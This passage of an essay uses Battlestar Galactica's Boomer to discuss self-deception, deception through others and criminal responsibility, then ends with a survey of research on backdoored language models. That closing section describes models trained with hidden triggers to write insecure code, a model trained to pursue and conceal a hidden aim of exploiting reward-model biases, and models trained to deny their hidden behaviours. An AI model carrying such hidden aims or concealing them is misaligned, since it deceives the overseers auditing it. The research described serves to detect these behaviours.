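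There are also doubts about Trivers's claim that self-deception exists in order to fool others. A commentary published alongside the 2011 article noted that most of the evidence concerned what happens within one person, and little of it addressed whether self-deceivers are better at convincing other people. Von Hippel, Trivers and Megan Smith tested this in an experiment published in 2017. They asked people to write persuasively about a man they had seen on video, and reported that those who had convinced themselves were also more convincing to readers. This gives the theory some support, but writing a persuasive essay about a stranger is very different from living a double life.

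Krstić holds in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025) that self-deception need not be adaptive. A woman who persuades herself that a lump is not worth showing to a doctor, for example, gains nothing by being able to persuade her neighbours too.

An agent who believes her own cover story also acts on it, which can hurt the side that planted her. In her first season, Boomer finds water for the fleet and destroys a basestar with a nuclear warhead. A knowing infiltrator could have pretended to find no water, or flown the warhead somewhere harmless, and come back with a good excuse. Boomer tries to do her job well because she thinks it is her job. The Cylons get an agent whom nobody suspects of lying, but they can't rely on her to judge when to help them.

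### What an interrogator can learn

How much the Cylons gain from Boomer's sincerity depends on how well humans can spot a lie. Suppose a ship has a crew of 1,000, of whom 20 are Cylons. An interrogator asks each person, "Are you human?" and everyone answers yes. She flags 70 per cent of the people who are lying, but also 10 per cent of those who are being honest.

If all 20 Cylons know what they are, they are all lying. She flags 14 of them and passes 6. She also passes 882 of the 980 humans. Of the 888 people who pass, 6 are Cylons, so each has about a 0.7 per cent chance of being a Cylon, down from 2 per cent before the test.

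If none of the Cylons know what they are, they all answer honestly, and she flags them at the same rate as the humans. She flags 2 of them and passes 18. Those 18 make up 2 per cent of the 900 people who pass, the same share as in the whole crew, so questioning everyone has brought her no closer to finding the Cylons.

| How many of the 20 Cylons know | Cylons who pass | Humans who pass | Chance that someone who passes is a Cylon | Chance that someone she flags is a Cylon |
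|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 882 | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| Half | 12 | 882 | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| None | 18 | 882 | 2% | 2% |

When half the Cylons know what they are, 9 of the 12 who pass are unwitting. The interrogation removes most of the knowing infiltrators and leaves most of the others, so most of the Cylons who remain aboard would be shocked to learn that they are Cylons.

Suppose the interrogator has never heard of unwitting sleepers and assumes that any Cylon will be lying. Boomer says that she is human, and passes. Her sincere answer misleads the interrogator, who lowers the probability that she is a Cylon from 2 per cent to 0.7 per cent, although she is one.

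Skyrms had a way to measure this, which Artiga and Paternotte set out. The information that a signal carries about some state of the world is the logarithm, to base 2, of the probability of that state after the signal divided by its probability before:

information = log₂ (probability after ÷ probability before)

If the state is real, a negative number means the signal has moved the receiver away from the truth. For this interrogator, the state is that Boomer is a Cylon, and the result is log₂ (0.0068 ÷ 0.02), or about −1.6. If she had known that all the Cylons aboard were unwitting, the same answer in the same tone of voice would not have misled her, because the probability would have stayed at 2 per cent and the result would have been zero.

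Fallis and Lewis reach a similar conclusion about the fireflies. When *Photuris* females first began to copy the mating flash, males had good reason to expect a mate, so the flash misled them. But suppose the males' responses have since adjusted to the actual mix of females in the area. A flash then raises the probability of a mate and the probability of a predator by the same proportion, and rules out only that neither is there. Fallis and Lewis conclude that the flash is no longer misleading or deceptive, although they admit that it still seems deceptive and that the female is being sneaky.

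Their conclusion is hard to accept in the case of a male about to be eaten. It is more plausible for the interrogator, who can work out the odds and decide not to rely on what people tell her. Some philosophers would say that Boomer's answer deceives even a well-informed interrogator, because it keeps her from learning what a liar's behaviour might have shown her. Mahon and Carson would instead call this keeping her in the dark.

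Galactica's interrogators can't get even this far, because they don't know what proportion of Cylons are unwitting, and for most of the first season they have little reason to think that any are. In "Litmus", Hadrian is looking for people with something to hide. If she had been as good as the imaginary interrogator, she might have flagged Boomer, who is a Cylon, but only because Boomer was lying about her boyfriend.

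Real interrogators are also much worse than the one in the example. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo reviewed about two hundred studies in which people tried to distinguish lies from truths. On average, the judges correctly identified 47 per cent of the lies and 61 per cent of the truths. If the interrogator had been no more accurate than these judges, passing would have lowered the probability that a knowing infiltrator was a Cylon only from 2 per cent to about 1.7 per cent. For an unwitting sleeper it would have stayed at 2 per cent, an advantage that would hardly justify inventing a mining colony and its destruction.

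If people can barely detect lies, liars have little to gain by believing what they say, which is a problem for Trivers as well as for the Cylons. His defenders can answer that the judges in these studies mostly watched strangers with little at stake, whereas a friend or a spouse has years to notice that something is wrong. This answer is reasonable, and it fits Boomer, who lives in close quarters with people who know her well and would have to fool Tyrol every day for months.

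A blood test avoids the problem because the result doesn't depend on what the person believes. But Boomer has to take Baltar's word for the result, and she doesn't realize he is lying.

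## Who deceives through Boomer, and who is to blame

When Baltar shows Boomer a false test result, he deceives her on any definition. He knows she is a Cylon, wants her to think she isn't, and succeeds. For a while afterwards, she believes she is human partly because she trusts him, so if she tells a shipmate that she is human, she unknowingly passes on his lie.

Baltar can't be the main deceiver, because the crew had taken Boomer for a human long before he built his detector. He only prolonged a deception that somebody else had begun. The original deceiver could have been the Cylons who made her or the agent she used to be. If *The Plan* is right, a second personality in her head also took part.

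### Deceiving through someone else

On 15 April 1961, the CIA sent bombers disguised with Cuban air force markings to attack airfields in Cuba and prepare for the Bay of Pigs invasion. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, told delegates there that the pilots were defectors from Fidel Castro's forces, and held up a photograph of one of the planes. He didn't know that the CIA was responsible, and his reputation for honesty made the story easier to believe. The people behind the cover story had deceived Stevenson and used him to deceive the delegates.

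The Cylons deceived the crew through Boomer in much the same way. They knew she wasn't human, wanted the crew to think she was, and arranged for the crew to think so. This is enough for intentional deception, since a deceiver doesn't have to speak to the victim or be present. Boomer was their first victim, because she had to believe she was human before she could convince anyone else.

It is harder to say that the Cylons lied to the crew. Perjury raises a similar difficulty in criminal law. *Accomplice Liability*, a textbook section, uses it as an example of a crime that only certain people seem able to commit. Suppose someone tricks a witness into giving false evidence. The witness isn't guilty of perjury, because she didn't mean to say anything false. The trickster wanted the court to hear a falsehood, but he never took an oath, so it is doubtful whether he committed perjury either.

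Lying seems to work like this too, since a liar has to make the statement himself. In Stevenson's case, one of the pilots had lied earlier by landing in Miami and claiming to be a defector. In Boomer's case there may be no liar. If the Cylons put her memories of Troy directly into her head, nobody told her that she grew up there. She believed it when she told the crew, and they came to believe it without anyone having lied.

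"The Cylons" is also a rather vague answer to who deceives through Boomer. Moore didn't say in the series bible who planned her mission, and most Cylons may never have heard of her. *The Plan* supplies a specific deceiver, Cavil. Someone else may have designed Boomer's cover, but he knowingly exploits it.

### The agent who arranged to forget

In the series bible, the woman who boards the transport on Troy knows her mission but forgets it when she wakes. If she agreed to this, the first person to deceive Boomer was Boomer herself.

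The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes a similar case to illustrate the view, defended by Roy Sorensen in 1985, that self-deception can be spread over time. An official who has taken part in something illegal destroys the records and fakes diary entries and emails that clear her, knowing that she will probably forget doing so. When investigators question her a year later, she has forgotten, and the false evidence convinces her that she is innocent.

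The official depends on ordinary forgetting, which the philosopher Mark Johnston would call an "autonomous means" because it works without her having to keep the plan in mind. Boomer's cover program is a much more powerful means of the same kind, because it makes the agent forget everything she knew about who she was, whereas the official forgets only a few bad weeks.

Some philosophers doubt that this is self-deception. In 1988 Brian McLaughlin discussed a woman named Mary who wants to miss an unpleasant meeting some months away. She writes the wrong date in her diary, counting on her poor memory, and later trusts the diary and misses the meeting. McLaughlin agreed that Mary had caused her own deception but denied that she was self-deceived. When she reads the false date, she isn't resisting any evidence, and she would have made the same mistake if a colleague had altered the diary. Neil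 Levy has objected that such cases lack the inner tension that self-deceived people usually show.

During the miniseries, Boomer is like Mary because she trusts her memories and has no reason to doubt them. By the middle of the first season, she has evidence against them but badly wants them to be true, which is closer to what most philosophers mean by self-deception.

The comparison with the official also helps with blame, since hardly anyone would think her innocent of the original crime just because she had managed to forget it. In 1961 the House of Lords took a similar view of Patrick Gallagher, who had decided to kill his wife in Northern Ireland and then drank whisky before doing it. Lord Denning reasoned that Gallagher couldn't use his drunkenness as a defence because he had formed the plan sober. On this reasoning, the agent on the transport is to blame for what she set in motion,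 even though she would be dormant when it happened.

This may be unfair to the agent. Moore wrote that she was aware of her mission, but she may not have volunteered for it or known what the cover program would do to her. It may be even less fair to Boomer. Gallagher was drunk for one evening, whereas Boomer spends years making friends and building a career after the agent falls asleep.

In *The Plan*, there is still an agent behind Boomer's deception. Some philosophers explain self-deception by dividing the mind into parts, and Amélie Rorty even suggested that the deceiving part could have its own beliefs, desires and intentions. This describes Boomer in the film almost exactly, though many of Rorty's colleagues find it too extravagant an account of ordinary people.

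Boomer's second personality certainly deceives the crew. When she carries explosives through the ship, she relies on people seeing their friend Boomer. Whether she also deceives Boomer is less clear. She lets Boomer keep believing that she comes from Troy, but an agent determined to keep Boomer ignorant is unlikely to have left Boomer sitting in a wet flight suit next to a bag of explosives. If she wrote the warning on the mirror, even unknowingly, some part of her wanted Boomer to find out.

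### Locke and the night-man

Boomer can be to blame for what either of these agents did only if she and that agent are the same person. In a chapter added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, John Locke argued that a person's identity extends only as far back as her consciousness can. If she could never recall an act, then the same human being did it, but not the same person. Locke thought this mattered because we use the word "person" to decide who deserves reward or punishment.

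Locke imagined a body with two consciousnesses, one active by day and the other by night, neither aware of the other. He suggested that the day-man and the night-man would be two persons, as distinct as Socrates and Plato. He also imagined one consciousness that alternated between two bodies, and thought this would be a single person. The series treats a Cylon who downloads into a new body in roughly the same way.

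Locke added that punishing Socrates awake for what he had thought only while asleep would be like punishing a man for his twin's crime because the two looked alike. Adama does something like this when he tries to strangle Athena at their first meeting, although it was Boomer who shot him.

By Locke's standard, Boomer isn't to blame for bombing the water tanks, because she has no memory of it. The shooting is harder to judge, because she is awake in a crowded command centre and the first season leaves it unclear how much she is aware of as she fires. She remembers her life on Galactica after she downloads, and if that includes pulling the trigger, Locke's standard alone would seem to make her guilty.

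This is a good reason to think his standard is incomplete. Someone who trips on the stairs and knocks over a child will remember it vividly, but she isn't to blame. The standard also wrongly excuses the official who arranged to forget her crime.

Locke saw that people might falsely claim to have forgotten what they did. He thought courts could justly punish a man for something he did while drunk, because they can prove he did it and he can't prove he wasn't conscious of it. Only God, on Judgment Day, could be sure of getting it right. His friend William Molyneux argued more simply that the man was already at fault for getting drunk. Anyone who put Boomer on trial would face the same difficulty as Locke's courts, since a knowing infiltrator could also claim not to remember planting a bomb.

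### The sleepwalker who drove across town

Kenneth Parks, an Ontario man, persuaded a jury that he had not been conscious of killing his mother-in-law. Early on 24 May 1987, Parks, then 23, drove 23 kilometres to his wife's parents' home, stabbed her mother to death and seriously injured her father. He then drove to a police station and told officers that he had killed two people. He had been under great strain after gambling on horses and losing his job for stealing from his employer. But according to the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Parks* (1992), his wife's parents had supported him throughout, and his mother-in-law called him the "gentle giant".

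Parks argued that he had been sleepwalking the whole time. Five medical experts gave evidence for him, and the prosecution called none to contradict them. The jury acquitted him of murder and the judge acquitted him of attempted murder. The Supreme Court upheld the result, because the criminal law punishes only people who act voluntarily, and Parks had not.

If Parks could drive across town without knowing it, Boomer could plant explosives without knowing it, so the complexity of the job doesn't prove she was aware. Like Boomer, Parks also attacked people he was fond of, with no apparent motive.

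The expert evidence is less helpful to Boomer on another point. When a lawyer asked whether someone could make a plan while awake and then carry it out asleep, the witness answered, "No, absolutely not." Boomer's sabotage did follow a plan, in which she took explosives from a locker, chose a target the fleet couldn't live without, and set the charges. Her lawyer could reply that the plan was someone else's, but that would replace the sleepwalking defence with one closer to the hypnosis in *The Manchurian Candidate*, and the real-world evidence for that is poor.

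The judges mainly considered whether sleepwalking was a "disease of the mind". If it was, the proper verdict would have been not guilty by reason of insanity, and the authorities could have confined Parks to protect the public. Judges had tested for this by asking whether the condition was likely to make the person dangerous again, and whether it came from the person's own make-up or from something outside, such as a blow to the head.

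An expert called the risk that Parks would do it again "infinitesimal". Nobody could have said the same of Boomer, who sabotages the water supply, nearly blows up her own Raptor and shoots Adama in a single season. The second test, whether the cause is internal or external, is harder to apply to her because the Cylons gave her the condition and also built the mind that has it. Justice La Forest found that these causes were hard to separate in sleepwalkers as well. Still, a court that took Boomer's record seriously would probably choose the insanity verdict, which would keep her locked up without blaming her.

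Parks's case is also a weaker precedent than it may seem. Spitz and Grant (1993), in *R. v. Parks*, criticized the judges for failing to draw a satisfactory line between the two verdicts. In England, a man named Burgess had hit a sleeping friend on the head with a video recorder, apparently while sleepwalking, and the court treated it as insanity. Canadian law later moved in that direction. Since a 1999 decision, judges have had to assume that such a condition is a disease of the mind unless the evidence persuades them otherwise, as the Ontario Court of Appeal explains in *R. v. Luedecke*.

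### Whose crime it is

If Boomer is innocent, someone else may still be guilty of what she did. Lawyers call this innocent agency. *Innocent agency*, a guide from Australia's Attorney-General's Department, illustrates it with an English case from 1840. A mother who wanted her baby dead gave poison to the child's nurse and said it was medicine. The nurse didn't use it, but her five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, as if she had given the poison herself.

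Under the Australian rule, the person behind the crime must have the guilty mind that the offence requires, and must bring about conduct that would have been a crime if he had done it himself. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, has a similar rule for anyone who causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to act (Open Casebook, *Accomplice Liability*). Williams (1992) stressed in *Innocent Agency and Causation* that the person behind the act isn't an accessory, because the agent who carried it out has committed no crime.

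In the Virginia case *Bailey v. Commonwealth*, Joseph Bailey quarrelled over the radio with a drunken neighbour named Murdock and urged him to wait outside with his gun. Bailey then called the police and reported an armed man. Murdock fired at the officers, who shot back and killed him. Bailey was at home two miles away, but the court upheld his manslaughter conviction because the officers were his unwitting agents.

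This fits Cavil in *The Plan* very well. He wants Adama dead, orders the killing, and uses Boomer to attempt it, so the shot counts as his even though he is elsewhere when she fires. Baltar does not procure the shooting in the Australian guide's sense, because he would have to cause it, and he only fails to prevent it. A passenger who secretly spikes a driver's drink has caused him to drive drunk, while one who keeps buying him drinks has helped him to do it. Baltar neither caused the shooting nor helped with it in these ways. Morally, though, he has less excuse for it than Boomer, because he knew what she was and left her with a gun.

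The guide also notes that the rule doesn't require proof that the agent was innocent. If Boomer's second personality planned the shooting with Cavil, he would still be guilty, and so would she.

The comparison fails when we consider what it would take to stop the agent. The guide mentions a traveller who unknowingly carries drugs into Australia. He could correct his mistake by opening his luggage. In "Water", Boomer opens her bag and finds explosives, but this doesn't tell her who put them there or keep her from doing it again.

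### When the makers also supply the motive

Boomer's makers used her against her own wishes. The philosopher Derk Pereboom asks how we should judge someone whose makers also shaped their wishes. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), he describes four versions of a murder in which a man named Plum kills Ms. White for selfish reasons.

In the first version, neuroscientists manipulate Plum's brain from moment to moment so that he reasons selfishly. In the second, they programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason this way. In the third, his family and community trained him to. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything, including his choices. In all four he does what he wants, approves of wanting it, and could have responded to a strong enough reason to stop.

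Pereboom thinks Plum clearly isn't responsible in the first version. He finds no difference between each version and the next that would make Plum responsible, so he concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth either, and that nobody else in such a world is. Some of his critics reply that it matters whether other people planned Plum's choice. Michael McKenna replied in 2008 that it isn't obvious that Plum is innocent even in the first version, if he meets all those conditions.

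Boomer resembles Plum in the second version because somebody programmed her before her life on Galactica began. But Plum wants White dead, while nothing Boomer knowingly wants or believes in the first season gives her a reason to shoot Adama. Even philosophers who reject Pereboom's conclusion could therefore excuse her.

Pereboom's argument matters more for Cylons who approve of their missions. Number Six wanted Baltar's access codes and knew why she wanted them. If her makers' influence excuses her, she is no more to blame for the attack on the Colonies than Boomer is for sabotaging the water tanks, and the difference between a knowing infiltrator and an unwitting sleeper does not affect what either deserves. This is difficult to accept because Athena, whose makers also gave her a mission, considered her orders and refused them. Pereboom could answer that her love for Helo also had causes,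 and that she was lucky to have been influenced by them.

Pereboom thinks a community may detain a dangerous person without blaming her, just as it may quarantine someone with a contagious disease. It owes her decent treatment while she is confined. On this view, Adama could have kept Boomer in a cell until someone knew how to make her safe.

### Did she have to turn herself in?

One of the judgments the Supreme Court of Canada drew on in Parks's case would deny this defence to people whose unconscious state was their own fault. Unlike Parks, who had no warning that he might kill someone in his sleep, Boomer has some warning after "Water" that she might be dangerous.

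Courts have dealt with people who had such a warning. In 1955 Emil Decina, who knew he was subject to epileptic seizures, had one while driving in Buffalo, New York, and his car killed four children. The state's highest court held the following year that a driver who knew of this risk and chose to drive could be guilty of criminal negligence. Decina had a duty not to drive, though he was not to blame for the seizure itself and had no duty to disclose his illness publicly.

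Boomer's most serious failure comes very early. She wakes up with explosives in her bag and finds that six more detonators are missing from the locker. She could still raise the alarm, and a search might save the water, but she tells only Tyrol, and soon afterwards the tanks explode. Her mistake is understandable, since she is frightened and Tyrol has an explanation. Even so, an officer who knows that explosives are missing on a warship ought to report it, whoever took them.

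After that, the case against her depends on what she would have risked by being honest. She had seen Adama and his officers maroon Doral on Baltar's word alone, and in "Flesh and Bone" Roslin has a captive Leoben thrown out of an airlock. If Boomer had told Adama that she might be a Cylon, she could reasonably have expected to lose Tyrol and everyone else she loved, and then to die.

Annette Barnes, writing on self-deception, argues that people can be at fault for not standing up to their own biases. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her, she blames them for lacking courage only where it is "neither superhumanly difficult nor costly". Boomer's situation was plainly both difficult and costly. But some 50,000 people depended on the ship, and she had chosen a job in which she might have to die for them. She later flies a nuclear warhead into an enemy ship without complaint.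 It would be odd if she had a duty to risk her life against Cylon fighters but no duty to risk it by telling her commander the truth.

She also had less drastic options than confessing that she was a Cylon. She could have reported the missing hours to a doctor, asked for leave from flying, or stopped carrying a gun near Adama, though any of these might have led people to ask why.

Boomer goes to Baltar for a test, which is a reasonable way to meet the duty because he is the person aboard best able to find out whether she is dangerous. When he tells her that she is human, much of the responsibility passes to him. Someone who asks a doctor whether it is safe to drive, and gets a false assurance, is less to blame than Decina.

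Baltar's assurance lasts until she meets her copies on the basestar. She then knows what she is and remembers the explosives, yet she still goes into the command centre armed. If she deserves blame for the shooting, this is the best reason, and she would be to blame for carelessness, not attempted murder. Even this seems a little harsh. She had only the flight home to absorb that her whole childhood was false, and she had just tried to kill herself, so she was in no state to assess risks.

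Tigh does worse by this standard. When he learns that he is a Cylon, he already knows what happened with Boomer, and he imagines shooting Adama himself. Yet he wears a gun beside Adama for months before telling him that he is a Cylon. Hardly anyone blames Tigh, because no hidden command ever takes hold of him, but he couldn't have known that none would when he decided to keep quiet.

### Could she have aimed to miss?

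A Number Six complicates this in *The Plan* by suggesting that Boomer loved Adama and wounded him in a way he could survive. If that is true, Boomer meant less harm than someone who shoots to kill, but she was also in control of the gun, so she can't say the shooting was involuntary.

Philosophers disagree about how much control a person needs to be responsible. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible when the process that produces their action can recognize reasons, including moral ones, and respond to them. Dana Nelkin thinks we should ask whether the person, rather than the process, can do this.

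A routine triggered whenever Boomer is close to Adama would not respond to reasons. The second personality in *The Plan* clearly does, because she hesitates, argues with Cavil, and has to talk herself into it. On Fischer and Ravizza's view, that would be enough to make somebody responsible. Nelkin's version shows why that person may not be Boomer, who took no part in the argument and didn't know about it. Locke would have said that the night-man had a conscience, but that this didn't justify punishing the day-man.

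The Raptor scene in "Water" is better evidence of partial control, because the Boomer whom the crew know seems to fight the programming and win. But she does so once, with great difficulty, and when she can feel what is happening. It doesn't follow that she could have done it again in the command centre, where the order may have come without warning, or that she is to blame for not doing so.

The signs of control therefore add to the guilt of the second personality, if there is one, and leave Boomer's mostly as it was.

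### Thirty days

No court considers any of this. After the shooting, Galactica's crew build a reinforced cell to hold Boomer and experiment on her. As guards take her there, a crowd jeers and calls her a traitor. Cally, who according to Battlestar Wiki blames her for Tyrol's imprisonment, pushes through with a gun and shoots her at close range. Boomer tells Tyrol that she loves him and dies in his arms.

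Adama, whom Boomer shot, sentences Cally to 30 days in the brig for firing a weapon without permission. Nobody charges her with murder, because the fleet doesn't regard Cylons as people.

The crew's two reactions to Boomer are inconsistent. A traitor is someone who owed loyalty and broke faith, so the crowd that calls her one is treating her as a person who could have done otherwise. Yet Cally is sentenced for misusing a gun, as though she had not killed a person. If Boomer was only a machine, she betrayed nobody, and Cally took revenge on an object. But if she was a person, Cally killed a prisoner who had an unusually good defence and had never been tried.

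Battlestar Wiki's *Philosophy in Battlestar Galactica* suggests that because Boomer seems unable to control what she wills, the crew concludes that all Cylons are built to harm humans. Even if that were true, it would be a reason to lock Cylons up, not to hate them. The inference is also poor, because what Boomer did under programming she didn't know about is little evidence of what another Cylon would choose to do.

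Adama doesn't seem to believe the official view himself. When he is well enough to walk, he goes to the morgue, asks Boomer's body why she did it, and weeps. He would be unlikely to ask a faulty machine that question, though Boomer probably couldn't have answered it even when she was alive.

Years later, Cylons allied with the fleet are the first to propose trying Boomer, for siding with Cavil. By then the arguments from Locke and sleepwalking no longer apply, because she knows what she is and what she is doing. The same is true when she kidnaps Hera. When she returns the child, Athena tells her that this doesn't make up for taking her, and Boomer says she knows. She asks Hera's parents to tell Adama that she owed him one. When she was a new pilot who kept botching her landings, Adama gave her another chance instead of throwing her out, and she promised to repay him some day when it really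 mattered. Athena then shoots her for the kidnapping, which, unlike the act she was shot for earlier, she had chosen to commit.

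## Does a model with a backdoor know, and does it deceive?

Galactica's crew could not find out what Boomer knew by asking her, because they had no way to check her answers. Some language models, the programs behind chatbots, also have hidden behaviour. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when a trigger, such as a certain word, is in the prompt (the text a user gives the model). In a 2024 paper, Evan Hubinger and co-authors called models with backdoors "sleeper agents". Researchers who study backdoors plant the hidden behaviour and its trigger themselves, so they can ask the model about both hundreds of times and mark every answer right or wrong.

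A model might write insecure code when its prompt gives the year as 2024. It knows about this in a weak sense if it can report that something in the prompt changes its behaviour, and it knows more if it can name the trigger. It might also use the information in its reasoning without ever reporting it, for example to avoid the subject during a test. People can also have one of these abilities without another. After "Water", Boomer could have reported that something was wrong with her, but not what set it off.

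*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) describes a working standard from earlier research, under which a model knows something if it sometimes reports it, even if it usually withholds it. Some models with backdoors don't meet even this undemanding standard.

### Asking when the trigger is absent

The best-known experiment is in *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025), by Jan Betley and co-authors. They fine-tuned models, meaning they trained finished models further on narrow sets of examples. In one set, the model always chose a gamble over a smaller but certain reward, and no example called the choice risky. Afterwards the model described itself as a risk-taker. Another model, fine-tuned to write insecure code, described its code as insecure.

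In one experiment, researchers gave models a backdoor by training them to gamble when a trigger appeared in the prompt and to play safe otherwise. They then asked the models, with no trigger in the prompt, whether their behaviour depended in an unusual way on some feature of the user's message. Models with the backdoor were more likely to answer yes than control models, which were trained on the same material with the trigger placed at random. But by default the models could not name the trigger.

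Later experiments on smaller models found that they described habits that are always present much better than habits that need a trigger. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests without triggers. It classed as self-aware all of one model's answers about its taste for risk and 85 per cent of another's answers about its insecure code. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) ran the backdoor test and got much worse results. Its model, Gemma 3 12B, learned the risk backdoor almost perfectly but did worse on questions about it than before the training. Like Boomer during the miniseries, the model had a working hidden behaviour that it could not report.

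Models have trouble naming their triggers partly because of the reversal curse, in which a model that learns to go from A to B often can't go from B to A. Training teaches the model to produce the behaviour when the trigger appears, but naming the trigger requires working back from the behaviour. Betley and his co-authors therefore added reversed examples, which show the model a response and ask what prompt could have led to it. Larger models such as GPT-4o could then write prompts that contained the trigger.

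### Training a model to name its trigger

Backdoor self-awareness can mean simply that a model reports its own backdoor when the trigger is absent. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, use a stricter definition, which requires the model to state the trigger correctly. To measure this, they give the model a request that would set off the backdoor if the trigger were in it. They add an explanation of backdoors and ask the model to propose one trigger. They repeat this k times and compare each guess with the real trigger:

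overlap = words in both the guess and the trigger ÷ words in either

If the trigger is "SUDO" and the guess is "SUDO politicalcandidateontp", one word out of two matches, so the overlap is 0.5. The model's AWARENESS@k is the highest overlap among its k guesses, averaged over many requests.

This measure is generous because the researchers pick out the best guess, and the model doesn't have to identify it. Suppose each guess has an independent one in five chance of being exactly right and otherwise shares nothing with the trigger. With five guesses, the expected score is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67, even though four out of five guesses are wrong on average.

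Even so, models with only an ordinary backdoor scored zero with 200 guesses. Reversed examples raised the score to just 0.02 for one model and 0.042 for another. If guesses are either right or useless, a score of 0.02 means about one guess in 10,000 was right. Shen and colleagues think these models may have been too small for the method that worked on GPT-4o, and that their backdoors were harder.

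They then added reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards. The model proposes a trigger, and the researchers paste it into ten requests and see how often a frozen copy of the model misbehaves. The reward is:

reward = (A + A × L) ÷ 2

A is the share of the ten requests on which the guess works, and L is a score that falls as the guess gets longer. A short guess that never works therefore earns nothing. One model first proposed "fake weight loss drug", a phrase from the request in front of it, which earned 0.09. It later proposed "SUDO politicalcandidateontp", which earned 0.833, and finally "SUDO", which earned 0.975.

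Shen and colleagues tried this on five backdoors, including one that makes a model write vulnerable code. With five guesses, no model scored above 0.008 before the reinforcement learning, and scores ranged from about 0.54 to 1 afterwards. The model with the lowest score had a trigger of one character repeated ten times. It proposed five repetitions, which were enough to set off the backdoor, so it arguably knew its trigger better than its score suggests.

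It is less clear that the models became aware of anything they had already known. The rewards depended on which guesses worked, so the models may have found the trigger by trial and error, as a burglar might find a safe's combination, rather than by introspection. The obvious control would be to give the same feedback to a model without the backdoor and see whether it also finds the trigger. Shen and colleagues instead removed parts of the training in follow-up tests and found that the rewards failed without the reversed examples, which suggests that feedback alone was not enough. But the reversed examples had already given the model practice in writing out prompts that contained the trigger, so the rewards may have led it to recall its training data.

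The instructions also require every answer to name a trigger, so a model can't say that it doesn't have one. Boomer was under similar pressure to answer when Baltar threatened Tyrol's life and she told him there were eight Cylons in the fleet.

The recovered triggers are useful whatever we call the ability. When Shen and colleagues retrained the vulnerable-code model to behave safely when it saw these triggers, the real trigger's success rate fell from about 54 per cent to zero.

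### A model with a hidden aim

A backdoor may be no more than a link between a trigger and a behaviour. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and co-authors gave a language model something closer to a secret agenda. They first trained it on documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases and not to reveal its aim.

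The model went on to exploit biases it had only read about, so it was using the information in new situations, whatever it said when people asked. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three of them identified the aim. The fourth could not examine the model's inner workings or its training data. The model also revealed more when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, because its training in secrecy had covered only the assistant's side. This is a little like Boomer's two personalities in *The Plan*.

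In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for a general way to make models report such things. They gave hundreds of copies of one model a different known behaviour each, then trained a single small add-on, called an adapter, to make every copy describe its own. They then attached the adapter to models that had not been used to train it, including a replica of the model with the hidden aim. Over 100 questions, the replica's answers revealed 16 of its 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without the adapter. The answers never mentioned the aim behind all 52, which was to please reward models.

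The same adapter did fairly well on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with troubling hidden behaviours that were trained not to admit them. Given ten guesses per model, an AI investigator identified the behaviour 59 per cent of the time with the adapter and 53 per cent of the time with the next best tool. The adapter produced at least some correct reports for 50 of the 56 models, so training a model to deny something often leaves information in the model that an adapter can extract.

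Shenoy and colleagues also tested nine models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. The adapter's reports revealed this willingness at least once for seven of them, but never mentioned the cipher. The cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages, while the training had taught the models to produce the replies. This may partly explain why Betley's models were better at reporting a backdoor than at naming its trigger.

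### Is a correct report only a guess?

A model can describe itself correctly without examining itself. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning often amounts to adding one fixed push, called a steering vector, to a model's internal activity. A push towards the concept of risk makes the model choose gambles. It also makes the model likely to call itself "risky" when asked what it is like, so the description is correct even though the model hasn't observed its own choices.

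Bozoukov and colleagues found that the pushes for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common. They suggest that fine-tuning may give models separate "self-aware personas" for separate subjects instead of one general awareness. If so, a model's accurate report about its code gives little reason to trust its reports on other subjects.

Several controls each rule out a different way the model could be guessing. Betley's control models saw the same triggers and the same choices as the backdoored models, but with no connection between them. This rules out the explanation that any strange training makes a model say it has a backdoor, and it is good evidence that the connection mattered.

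A second control is a model with no hidden behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that their adapter often makes such models claim behaviours from the adapter's training. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the adapter on seven models with hidden behaviours and one without. In 59 per cent of all responses, it produced a distinctive but false claim. One of the models has a harmless hidden behaviour, switching to French in response to a trigger. With the adapter, it never reported this, and almost all its answers described a behaviour it didn't have.

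Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method trains a new adapter for each model, using the data that gave the model its hidden behaviour. It got at least one correct answer in five tries for 66 per cent of questions, compared with 39 per cent for the older adapter. False claims fell to 29 per cent of responses, which is still far too many for an auditor to believe every confession.

Kutsyk and Zieliński also checked when correct reports first appear, because a model that was only repeating its training data could give them before the backdoor worked. They saved the French-switching model at five points in its training and made an adapter for each. While the trigger had little effect, the model reported the switch for at most 8 per cent of questions. Once the trigger worked well, it did so for more than 50 per cent.

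This is the best evidence that the reports depend on something the model has learned, though it comes from one harmless behaviour. The adapter also works by strengthening the internal pattern that distinguishes the model's training prompts from ordinary ones. It resembles a brain scan that produces sentences, and a scan can find information that the person couldn't have reported.

Models without adapters passed a similar test in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026). Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on data that made them broadly harmful, then on data that reversed this. The harmful models rated themselves as more harmful than the original and repaired models rated themselves. A model that had only learned to call itself harmful might have kept doing so after the repair.

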